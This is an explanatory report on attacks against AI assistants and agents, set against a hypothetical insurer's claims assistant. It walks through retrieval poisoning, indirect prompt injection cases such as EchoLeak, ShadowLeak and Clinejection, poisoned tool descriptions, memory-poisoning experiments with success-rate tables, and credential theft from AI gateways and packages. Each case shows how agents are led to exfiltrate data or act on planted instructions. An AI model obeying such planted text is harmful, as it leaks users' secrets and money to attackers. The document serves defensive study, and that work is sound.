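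The team then tested an attacker who knows how the filter works and paraphrases the question instead of copying it. The check for repeated questions caught almost nothing, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%. Turning on the language model check cut that rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers by 18 points, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question, a long wait for a claims handler with a customer on the phone. Munir and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows which embedding model the filter uses.

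The language model check would be of little use for the insurer's inspection limit. The model has no stored information about the limit to compare with the letter, and TRIS keeps a passage when the model's check is inconclusive. Astute RAG has the same weakness because it also relies on information the model learned in training.

Retrieval defences would probably perform worse in practice than in most published tests. Xu and colleagues found that few researchers test a defence against attackers who know about it, and that studies differ too much in their attackers and measurements for anyone to rank the defences. A filter is still worth having for a company if it adds as little overhead as the first two TRIS checks, since it stops attackers who copy a published method, but it doesn't replace keeping text from untrusted sources out of the index.

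### Tracing a false answer to its document

When a system gives a false answer, the company has to find the document that caused it. This is easier than tracing a fault in a trained model, because only a few passages were in the model's input. Xu and colleagues describe two methods for narrowing the search. RAGForensics traces a false answer to the passages responsible, and the method in *Who Taught the Lie?* scores how responsible each passage is, using evidence from both the retrieval and the answer.

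Both methods require someone to suspect an answer first. Zou and colleagues consider manual checks impractical as a general defence, because models also make mistakes for many reasons unrelated to poisoning, and investigating each one takes time. The insurer might not suspect anything until an auditor asked why it had paid a £9,000 claim without an inspection.

By then, the index may have changed, and running the same question again may retrieve different passages. The insurer therefore needs a log of which passages the assistant used for each answer and which version of each document they came from. With that log, the data team could find the letter in minutes, delete it from the index and list every other answer that had relied on it. The insurer would then need to review the claims involved, because deleting the letter does not recover money already paid.

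## Planted instructions that make an AI agent disclose secrets

The fraudster's letter in the insurer's index can cause an overpayment, but to obtain a password it would have to contain instructions, which would make it an indirect prompt injection. Unlike a false fact, which matters only when someone asks about its subject, an instruction can take effect during any task in which the agent reads it. It can also make the agent act, using whatever credentials the agent holds. Comparing retrieved passages with one another is a less useful defence here, because the insurer's genuine documents don't contradict an instruction.

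### Why models confuse instructions with data

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent, David C explains, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens. A developer can put markers around a document to label it as data, but the markers are only more tokens. They make the model less likely to follow instructions in the document, but it still can. In David C's example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides text in theirs telling the system to approve them.

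Training the model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work either, because users sometimes want it to follow those instructions. For example, a claims handler may ask the assistant to follow the steps in the claims manual.

### Three conditions for a leak

An agent can leak secrets to an attacker only if it reads content the attacker can write, has access to private data, and can send information to a place the attacker can see (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

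The insurer can prevent the leak by removing any one of three capabilities. If the assistant reads only the claims manual, an outsider cannot give it instructions. If it reads customers' emails but can open nothing else, it has no secrets to disclose, even if a hostile email contains instructions to do so. If it reads the emails and has access to the customer database but cannot send anything out, the data stays inside the company.

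The third condition, a way to send data out, is the hardest to check. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from a website, which receives any stolen text included in the image's address. A link can leak text in the same way if the user clicks it. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route the data takes out. They can't do this for a company that combines tools from several vendors, because one vendor's tool may read the private data while another's sends it out.

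Preventing an agent from sending information outside the organization stops leaks, but the agent may still do other damage, such as deleting records or approving a payment.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and puts sensitive details from the documents into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking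 anything.

The attack could have leaked anything Copilot could open for that employee, including internal files and messages. At the insurer, that might include the database password one engineer sent another.

Microsoft already had three safeguards. A classifier screened text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The attack got past all three. It got around the browser rule by using an approved Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites.

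Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and companies can reportedly restrict its use of external messages. Microsoft said it knew of no customers attacked this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

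Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI system in commercial use. This claim is hard to reconcile with Willison's list of similar flaws in commercial products, which starts with ChatGPT in April 2023. As with EchoLeak, researchers found these flaws and vendors fixed almost all of them promptly.

A related attack called ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. It worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so the user's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its logs.

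### A coding agent near the publishing keys

In December 2025, Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports, or "issues", filed in its public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

The agent could only read the source code, not change it. But its job shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly release job, and the release job held the tokens for publishing Cline's software. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in an issue, have the agent tamper with the cache, and collect the tokens when the release job loaded the altered files.

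The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026 (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*, 2026). Cline did nothing about it until he published the details on February 9. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active.

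On February 17, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that installed a program called OpenClaw on users' machines. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says no malicious code reached users. The altered version remained the current release for about eight hours.

The token probably leaked through the agent, but nobody has confirmed this. The injection worked in every test Khan ran on his own copy of the repository. He also found signs that someone had tampered with the real cache between January 31 and February 3, but he couldn't tell how they got in.

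Cline's agent shows that the insurer would have to check which other programs use files that its agent can change, as well as list the secrets the agent can open. Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials and has given up long-lived npm tokens.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also put the instructions in a tool's description. *MCP-ITP* (2026) defines this attack, tool poisoning, as embedding malicious instructions in a description that enters the model's input when the agent registers the tool. The model therefore reads the instructions even if it never uses the tool.

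Suppose the insurer connects a free service that checks postcodes. The service's description could contain an instruction for the model to send the customer's full record with every request, supposedly to improve accuracy. This setup would meet all three conditions for a leak, because the service supplies the instructions and receives the data, and the assistant can already open the records. The service's code could be harmless, in which case a scan for malicious code would find nothing.

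*MCPTox* (2025) tested 20 agents with poisoned tool descriptions based on real MCP servers. Many followed the planted instructions more than 60% of the time, and the highest rate was 72%. However, *MCP-ITP* reports that injection methods designed for documents and tool results are much less effective when attackers simply move them into tool descriptions.

A company can at least read a tool's description before connecting the tool, but it cannot review future emails in advance. It would need to check the description again whenever the supplier changed it.

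### Poisoned memory

Many agents have a long-term memory that stores notes from past sessions, such as a user's preferences. If an agent saves an attacker's instruction there, it may act on the instruction weeks later, when the email that contained it is no longer in the model's input.

If an agent has memory, the three conditions also need not all hold in the same session. The insurer's assistant might read a hostile email on Monday, when it cannot access the customer database, and follow the email's instruction on Friday, when it can.

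In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how far the effects of one planted entry spread. They built sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, and attached malicious text to one tool result during the first task. The simulated attacker did nothing after that. They ran the sequences on an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five open-source memory systems, then repeated the test with malicious text tuned to each system.

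| Memory system | Sequences in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Success with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

The storage column includes rewritten or partial versions of the text. Mem0 stored the text less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and drops some detail. Graphiti almost always stored the text but seldom retrieved it, because its searches return short facts about how things are related instead of the full record. Graphiti was the most resistant system on all four models tested.

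Deleting the original entry may not remove the planted instruction from an agent's memory, because agents sometimes copied the instruction into new entries after acting on it. Of the later tasks that retrieved the untuned text, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one such copy, depending on the memory system.

These tests began with an empty memory, which makes a planted entry easier to retrieve. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed the four kinds of task, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, the rate for Memora, and in none with Letta. Memora's successes were spread widely, however, and the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of its sequences. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticises an earlier study for largely using idealised conditions. That study reported success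 rates above 70% on most of its datasets.

The choice of model matters as well. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models with documents designed to plant a false memory about the user. The attack has three stages, so its chance of success is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

One set of false memories was meant to change an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory and the later request was on a related subject, multiplying the rates at which false memories were stored, retrieved and used gives an overall success rate of about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60) and about 63% for DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80). Almost all of the difference comes from storage, because Claude rarely stored the false memory but used it 60% of the time once it was retrieved. When the later request was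 on an unrelated subject, the system retrieved the false memory only 13% to 18% of the time. Memories meant to send data to an outsider were among the harder to plant.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them planted the memory on each site. They chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so this result doesn't contradict Claude's low overall rate.

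Some companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that, in links seen in email traffic over 60 days, it had found 50 different prompts telling an assistant to remember a company, typically as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, and one of the companies sold security products. Most of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which open the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. Free software tools create such buttons.

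Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. All of the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and none was trying to steal credentials. But an assistant that stores a stranger's recommendation after one click might also store a more harmful instruction. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests that security teams search email for links that open an AI assistant with a request containing words such as "remember".

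### Training models to resist

Developers train their models to ignore instructions in documents, and a public competition in late 2025 tested how well this works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a code comment. They had to use it to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply.

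Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. The competition also tested an older generation of models. The organisers have repeated it several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

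Even a success rate of 0.5% is risky if the attacker can keep trying. In the competition, attacks kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate as the number of attempts grew. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fraudster could easily send 200 emails to an insurer's claims mailbox under different names.

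### Filters and warnings

Filters look for injected instructions and remove or block them before the model reads them. They work well against known attacks, but many fail when attackers adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences of various kinds with fixed and adaptive attacks. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

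Filters can also block useful work, for instance by mistaking genuine instructions in the claims manual for an attack. Ma and colleagues conclude that most of the filters and other defences they tested either are insecure or make the agent considerably less useful.

Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If 20 different hostile emails each have a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. David C advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

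An easier defence is to warn the model in its instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine a warning against saving memories from outside documents, then tested it on attacks meant to change the assistant's preferences or beliefs. The table shows how often each model stored the planted memory.

| Model | No defence | Warning | Warning, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
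| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |

The models still saved memories when the user asked them to, so the warning interfered little with useful work and is worth adding. But a company should test it on its own model, because the same wording fully protected Claude and Gemini, while Kimi still stored almost two-thirds of the memories planted by the adaptive attack.

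Warning an agent about planted instructions does not change what it is able to do. In April 2026, researchers showed that comments and titles on GitHub could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal credentials, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agents exposed the credentials on GitHub itself, for example in a log, so blocking connections to unknown websites would not have been enough. In response, Google added warnings to its agent's instructions, and Anthropic blocked one of the commands its agent could use. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design. Aonan Guan, who led the research, told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools and that Anthropic's still had more access than a security review needs.

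### Human approval

A person who approves each action can stop an attack that has already fooled the model, but it is uncertain how often people would notice one. Users tend to see only the agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues argue that the full record of its actions is too long and complex for most people to check. In one of their scenarios, the agent marks an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to look further.

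Approval also covers only the actions that the system submits for approval. In EchoLeak, the software loaded the image automatically, without asking for approval. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the npm token could publish without that approval.

The insurer's payment step is a good place to require approval because payments are fairly few and a mistake is expensive. The approval screen should take the amount and bank account directly from the payment system and show them beside the original estimate, so the handler does not have to rely on the assistant's summary.

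### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

The most dependable defences use ordinary software to restrict what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. David C recommends putting more effort into these restrictions than into keeping hostile text away from the model. He names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on such designs.

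Suppose a claims handler asks an AI assistant to draft a payment for a burst pipe. Before the assistant reads anything from the customer, the software fixes the steps from the handler's request: read the estimate, check the policy, and draft one payment to the policyholder. A model with no tools then reads the estimate. Because the software accepts only a number from that model, the payment amount, instructions hidden in the estimate cannot add a step, change who receives the money or obtain a password.

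This design stops planted instructions, but the customer can still lie about the amount, so the insurer would still need to check the estimate.

In the *AutoDojo* tests, five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on the GPT-4o mini agent. The adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. Such restrictions need a clear statement of what the agent is supposed to do. This fits another of Ma and colleagues' findings, that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and the agent has to take its task from the content. A handler who asks the assistant to "deal with this email" doesn't specify which actions the software should allow. The insurer might have to give up such requests, which are among the most convenient uses of an agent.

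The company should also watch for a series of failed tool calls. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so these failures may be an early sign of an attack. In a case like ShadowLeak, though, the company would need the provider's logs as well as its own.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The insurer's assistant doesn't meet that standard, because it reads strangers' emails, opens customers' records and drafts payments. To follow the advice, the insurer could have an agent read the emails and sort them by type, with no access to the customer database, and have staff look up the records and draft the payments.

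## Stealing the keys and tokens that connect AI systems

A thief can steal the insurer's keys without tricking the assistant into revealing them, because people and programs copy keys into many other places a thief can reach, such as a public code repository, an engineer's laptop or a supplier's servers. Most of the techniques are older than language models, but AI has increased the number of keys worth stealing because each model provider, search service and tool connection usually needs its own.

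### Where the keys end up

An engineer at the insurer might first try out a language model in a notebook, a file that mixes code with its results. The quickest way to get it working is to paste in the API key, and anyone who later receives the notebook receives the key too. Similar shortcuts leave credentials all over a company:

| Place | How a credential gets there | Who may be able to read it |
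|---|---|---|
| Source code and notebooks | Someone types a key into the code to get it working | Everyone with access to the files, or the whole internet if they are public |
| Configuration files for tools | Someone follows a setup guide that puts the key in the settings | Any program running under the same user's account |
| Prompts, chats and support tickets | Someone pastes in a key while asking for help | Colleagues, the supplier, and any assistant that searches the messages |
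| Logs and traces | Software records a whole request, including the key sent with it | Administrators and users of monitoring tools |
| Gateway databases | An administrator stores the providers' keys there | Anyone who can query the database |

Setup guides contribute to key leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the instructions for popular MCP servers often show the key written directly into a settings file, which developers then upload with the rest of their code.

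People are also less careful with secrets in private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the leaks it found inside companies, 28% were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords while trying to fix something urgently. Only 4% appeared both in code and in these tools. A company that scans only its code would miss more than a quarter of its leaks, including ones like the database password that one of the insurer's engineers sent another.

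### Keys published by accident

The easiest keys to steal are those their owners have published. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans new commits (saved changes to code) in public GitHub repositories. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new leaked credentials, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%, including about 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

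GitGuardian did not test all of these keys. Its software counts any string with a distinctive enough format as a secret, so the AI total includes keys that no longer worked. The company also added many detectors for AI services during the year, which may explain some of the growth, although it rescanned earlier years with the updated software to keep the comparison fair.

GitGuardian did check a smaller group of secrets, those in configuration files for MCP servers. The files contained 24,008 different secrets, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian found them. They included keys for Google and the search service Perplexity, as well as database passwords. The true number of usable secrets may be higher, since GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of credential.

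A leaked key can stay useful for years. GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing a key can break every program that relies on it, and companies often don't know which programs those are. Deleting the key from the code doesn't help much, because the repository's history keeps the old version.

AI coding tools may have made such leaks more common for a while. In August 2025, commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without it. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people. For much of the year, these commits were also about twice as long as others, so each one had more chances to leak a secret.

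Some published keys end up in training data. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) of Truffle Security describes a search for them. The company ran its open-source scanner, TruffleHog, over 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, the public web archive. It counted only the secrets it could use to log in to the services they belonged to.

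The scan found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Most appeared on more than one page, and a single key for a service that rates neighbourhoods appeared 57,029 times. Nearly 1,500 were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service, which web developers had written into the visible code of their pages.

The evidence does not fully support the title. Leon says DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl, but he scanned the archive itself, not the text left after DeepSeek's filtering. He also did not test whether any model would repeat the keys. A thief would have little reason to extract them from a model, since anyone can download the archive and run the same scanner. Leon was more concerned that models learn from these pages to write keys into code, which would produce more leaks. Truffle Security could not realistically contact 12,000 website owners, so it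 worked with the most affected services to revoke or replace several thousand keys.

### Malware and phishing

Unpublished keys are often stored on a developer's computer. An infostealer is malware that searches the computer for saved passwords, browser sessions and files containing keys, and sends copies to the attacker.

Criminals have begun to use the popularity of AI tools to spread such programs. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes fake download pages for Claude that installed a program giving the attacker remote control of the computer. Another campaign spread an infostealer called MacSync through shared ChatGPT conversations. The links led to the real ChatGPT website, so checking the address would not have warned the victim. The campaign used a trick called ClickFix, in which a page persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, for instance by presenting it as the fix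 for a technical problem.

In phishing, the attacker impersonates someone the victim trusts in order to obtain a password or get malware installed. Phishing increasingly happens by telephone. Sophos cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, showing that 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing and 6% with email phishing. A good target for an attacker interested in AI systems would be the administrator of a company's account with a model provider, who can usually create new keys.

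In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, altered software packages searched the computers that installed them for secrets. GitGuardian later analysed what the packages had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the caches of development tools, so a developer who deleted one copy would probably have left several others.

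About 59% of the machines were automated servers that build and test software, not personal computers. Training staff to recognise phishing does not protect these servers. GitGuardian thinks the true number of secrets on developers' machines is higher, because the malware did not search the folders where AI agents keep their memories.

### The LiteLLM database flaw

An AI gateway holds a company's keys for all its model providers, so a thief who breaks into it may not need to search many machines. The gateway has to send these keys to the providers, so it must store them in a form it can recover. It can't keep only a hash of each key, as a website can with its users' passwords.

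Clark (2026), of the security company Sysdig, reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that one entry in LiteLLM's database often holds a key to an OpenAI account with a monthly spending limit of tens of thousands of dollars. Other entries may hold an Anthropic key with administrator rights or a credential for Amazon's cloud. Itai Goldman of Miggo Security told the trade publication SC Media that the prompts and replies passing through the LiteLLM gateway may also contain trade secrets.

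According to SecurityWeek, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw in April 2026 that could expose this database and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The gateway looks up each caller's key before deciding whether to admit the caller. Affected versions copied the caller's input directly into the database query, which allowed SQL injection. Anyone who could connect to the gateway over the network could therefore attack it without an account. The maintainers fixed the flaw with a parameterised query.

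Sysdig recorded the first attempt to use the flaw on April 26. The attacker asked for three kinds of record:

- the virtual keys and the master key
- the stored credentials for model providers
- the gateway's own settings, which typically include the master key and the details for connecting to the database

The settings matter because the master key can also decrypt the providers' keys if the operator has not set a separate encryption secret.

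The attacker seems to have known what to look for. They ignored the tables that list users and teams. When a lowercase table name returned nothing, they tried again with LiteLLM's exact capitalization. Clark concludes that they had either studied the software's public source code or gotten help from a language model.

The attempt came 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global database of security advisories, which many companies' alert systems use. But LiteLLM's maintainers had published their own advisory on April 20, more than five days before the attempt. The often-repeated figure of 36 hours therefore applies only to companies that relied on automatic alerts. Companies and attackers watching LiteLLM's own page had more than five days to act.

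SecurityWeek reported that the attacker had accessed the tables, but Clark's evidence doesn't establish that. His team saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, and he describes the finding as a fast and precise attempt, not a confirmed compromise. Still, he advises anyone who ran an affected version on the open internet to assume that an attacker has read the database.

The attack did not depend on altered software, unlike the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026 (LiteLLM, 2026). Other servers besides gateways also concentrate keys in this way. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for other people. The flaw exposed a token that would have let an attacker run code on more than 3,000 of those servers and collect the keys of thousands of customers.

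### Keys written to logs

Sometimes a gateway copies keys to less protected places without any attack. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (March 2026) describes a case involving guardrails, which are checks that a company adds to screen requests or replies. A guardrail is supposed to return a short result, which LiteLLM logs. Some companies had written guardrails that returned the entire request, and LiteLLM logged it without removing the sensitive parts. These included the authorization header, the line that contains a program's key.

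Administrators could see the keys in plain text in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see them in its traces, which are step-by-step records of how software handled each request. At the insurer, the exposed key would probably have been the claims assistant's virtual key. The leak affected only companies whose guardrails behaved this way, and it did not let outsiders in. But companies often give far more people access to monitoring tools than to the gateway's database, and a thief who steals one analyst's password can search the traces too.

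LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3 but lists the fault's duration as unknown, so companies can't tell from the report how far back to check their logs.

Braintrust, which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, had a similar fault in the code that connects its product to LiteLLM. The code could record the providers' own keys in its traces, including credentials for Amazon's cloud, when a developer passed them directly in a call. It did not record keys that LiteLLM loaded from its environment. Installing the corrected version stops new leaks but does not remove any keys already in old traces.

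### The Salesloft Drift theft

An OAuth connection can expose a company that has leaked nothing itself, because its supplier holds the token. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from one supplier to copy data from hundreds of companies.

The supplier was Salesloft, which makes sales software. Its product Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their own customer records, so that it could read and update those records.

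According to the investigation summaries on Clari/Salesloft's Trust Center, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

It is still unclear how the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account and how they moved from there to Amazon's cloud. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had explained neither step. According to Mandiant's closing summary, which covers the period to the end of that month, the intruder stole secrets from the settings of Salesloft's software, and during the clean-up investigators replaced secrets they had found in the code. One of these secrets may have given the intruder access to the cloud account, but the summary does not confirm this.

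Multifactor login, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, did not stop the thieves because they never had to log in as a person. According to Salesloft's instructions for reconnecting Drift, an administrator clicks a button, logs in to Salesforce, giving any second proof required, and authorises the connection. Salesforce then issues tokens, which Drift presents from then on instead of logging in. The thieves presented the same tokens from their own servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they also had refresh tokens, which allowed them to renew their access.

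In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google and Mandiant, report that the thieves then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The data included user details, sales records and customer support cases. The thieves searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the thieves' main purpose was to harvest credentials.

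The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) has published the most detailed account by a victim. Someone used the stolen Drift credential to enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days studying how the records were organised and how fast the system allowed copying. On August 17 they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

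Cloudflare does not ask customers to include secrets in support cases, but some had done so. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them. Customers may also have pasted in passwords for other companies' systems. Cloudflare could not replace those, so it asked customers to change any credentials they had shared in a case.

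The thieves appear to have tested credentials as they went. On August 9, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they used TruffleHog, the same free scanner that Leon's company ran on Common Crawl, to check whether a Cloudflare customer's token worked, and it didn't. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but suggests it may have been in data from an earlier victim.

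Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare did not hear about the theft until August 23, six days after it had lost the data. Salesloft also described the damage too narrowly at first, saying that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28 Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic, which had received no warning, checked its systems and found that its Salesforce account was untouched but that the Drift Email connection had exposed one mailbox.

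Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens for all its customers at once. It could not revoke the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other software, so it had to ask those customers to revoke each key themselves.

Nobody has published an exact number of victims. Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and Cloudflare also speaks of hundreds. A September article in The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact. Some of the 700 may have had a vulnerable connection without losing data, and some companies that did lose data may not have disclosed it.

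None of these accounts describes an attack on Drift's language model, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. If the insurer used a similar chat agent on its website and connected it to the claims records, a thief who broke into the agent's supplier could read the customers' letters without sending the insurer an email.

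## Credential theft through AI software packages and add-ons

The Salesloft thieves had to break into a supplier that held its customers' tokens. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker instead tampers with software from a trusted source, so victims install the attacker's program on their own machines.

### How a trusted package becomes a credential stealer

Developers build most AI software from packages, which are ready-made code they download from public registries. PyPI is the main registry for Python, the usual language of AI development. A project's build software typically uses a token to publish new versions there. Anyone who steals the token can publish a version under the project's name.

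The attacker then only has to wait for the insurer to install the new version. If the insurer's engineers listed the package without specifying a version, a server downloads the newest one each time it rebuilds the claims assistant, and runs any credential stealer in that version. The engineers may not know they use the package, because the installer also fetches the packages that other packages depend on.

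Machines that install AI packages tend to hold many credentials. An engineer's laptop may have keys for several model providers and a login for the company's cloud account. Build servers often hold the credentials for changing the company's live systems. If the company publishes software, a build server may also hold the publishing token, which a thief can use to add credential-stealing code to the company's package.

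### The compromised scanner

In March 2026, LiteLLM, the open-source AI gateway, became part of such a chain, which began with Trivy, a free program that developers use to scan their software for known security flaws. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP misused one of the Trivy project's service accounts to release a malicious version of the program, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

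The group also changed 75 of the 76 tags on the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to one state of the code, and anyone who controls the repository can point it to different code. A project set to use an older, trusted version through one of those tags would have received the malicious one.

LiteLLM ran Trivy, a security scanner, whenever it built its software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses in that process. The build did not specify a version of Trivy, so it fetched the compromised one. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment also stored the tokens for publishing LiteLLM as permanent secrets, which Trivy could read but did not need. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft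 on a GitHub build machine, but Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on a different service, CircleCI.

On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen token to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's build process and left its source code on GitHub unchanged, so an engineer who reviewed that code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong with it.

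According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens (which control a company's servers) and SSH keys (which open remote machines), then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. In the first version, the malicious code was in the gateway component. The second version added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM.

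The second version also caused noticeable problems that led to its discovery. A developer named McMahon noticed it because a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory began to stutter, with its processor at 100%, and eventually needed a forced restart, according to an account quoted by InfoQ (2026). Malware that used less processing power might have gone unnoticed for longer.

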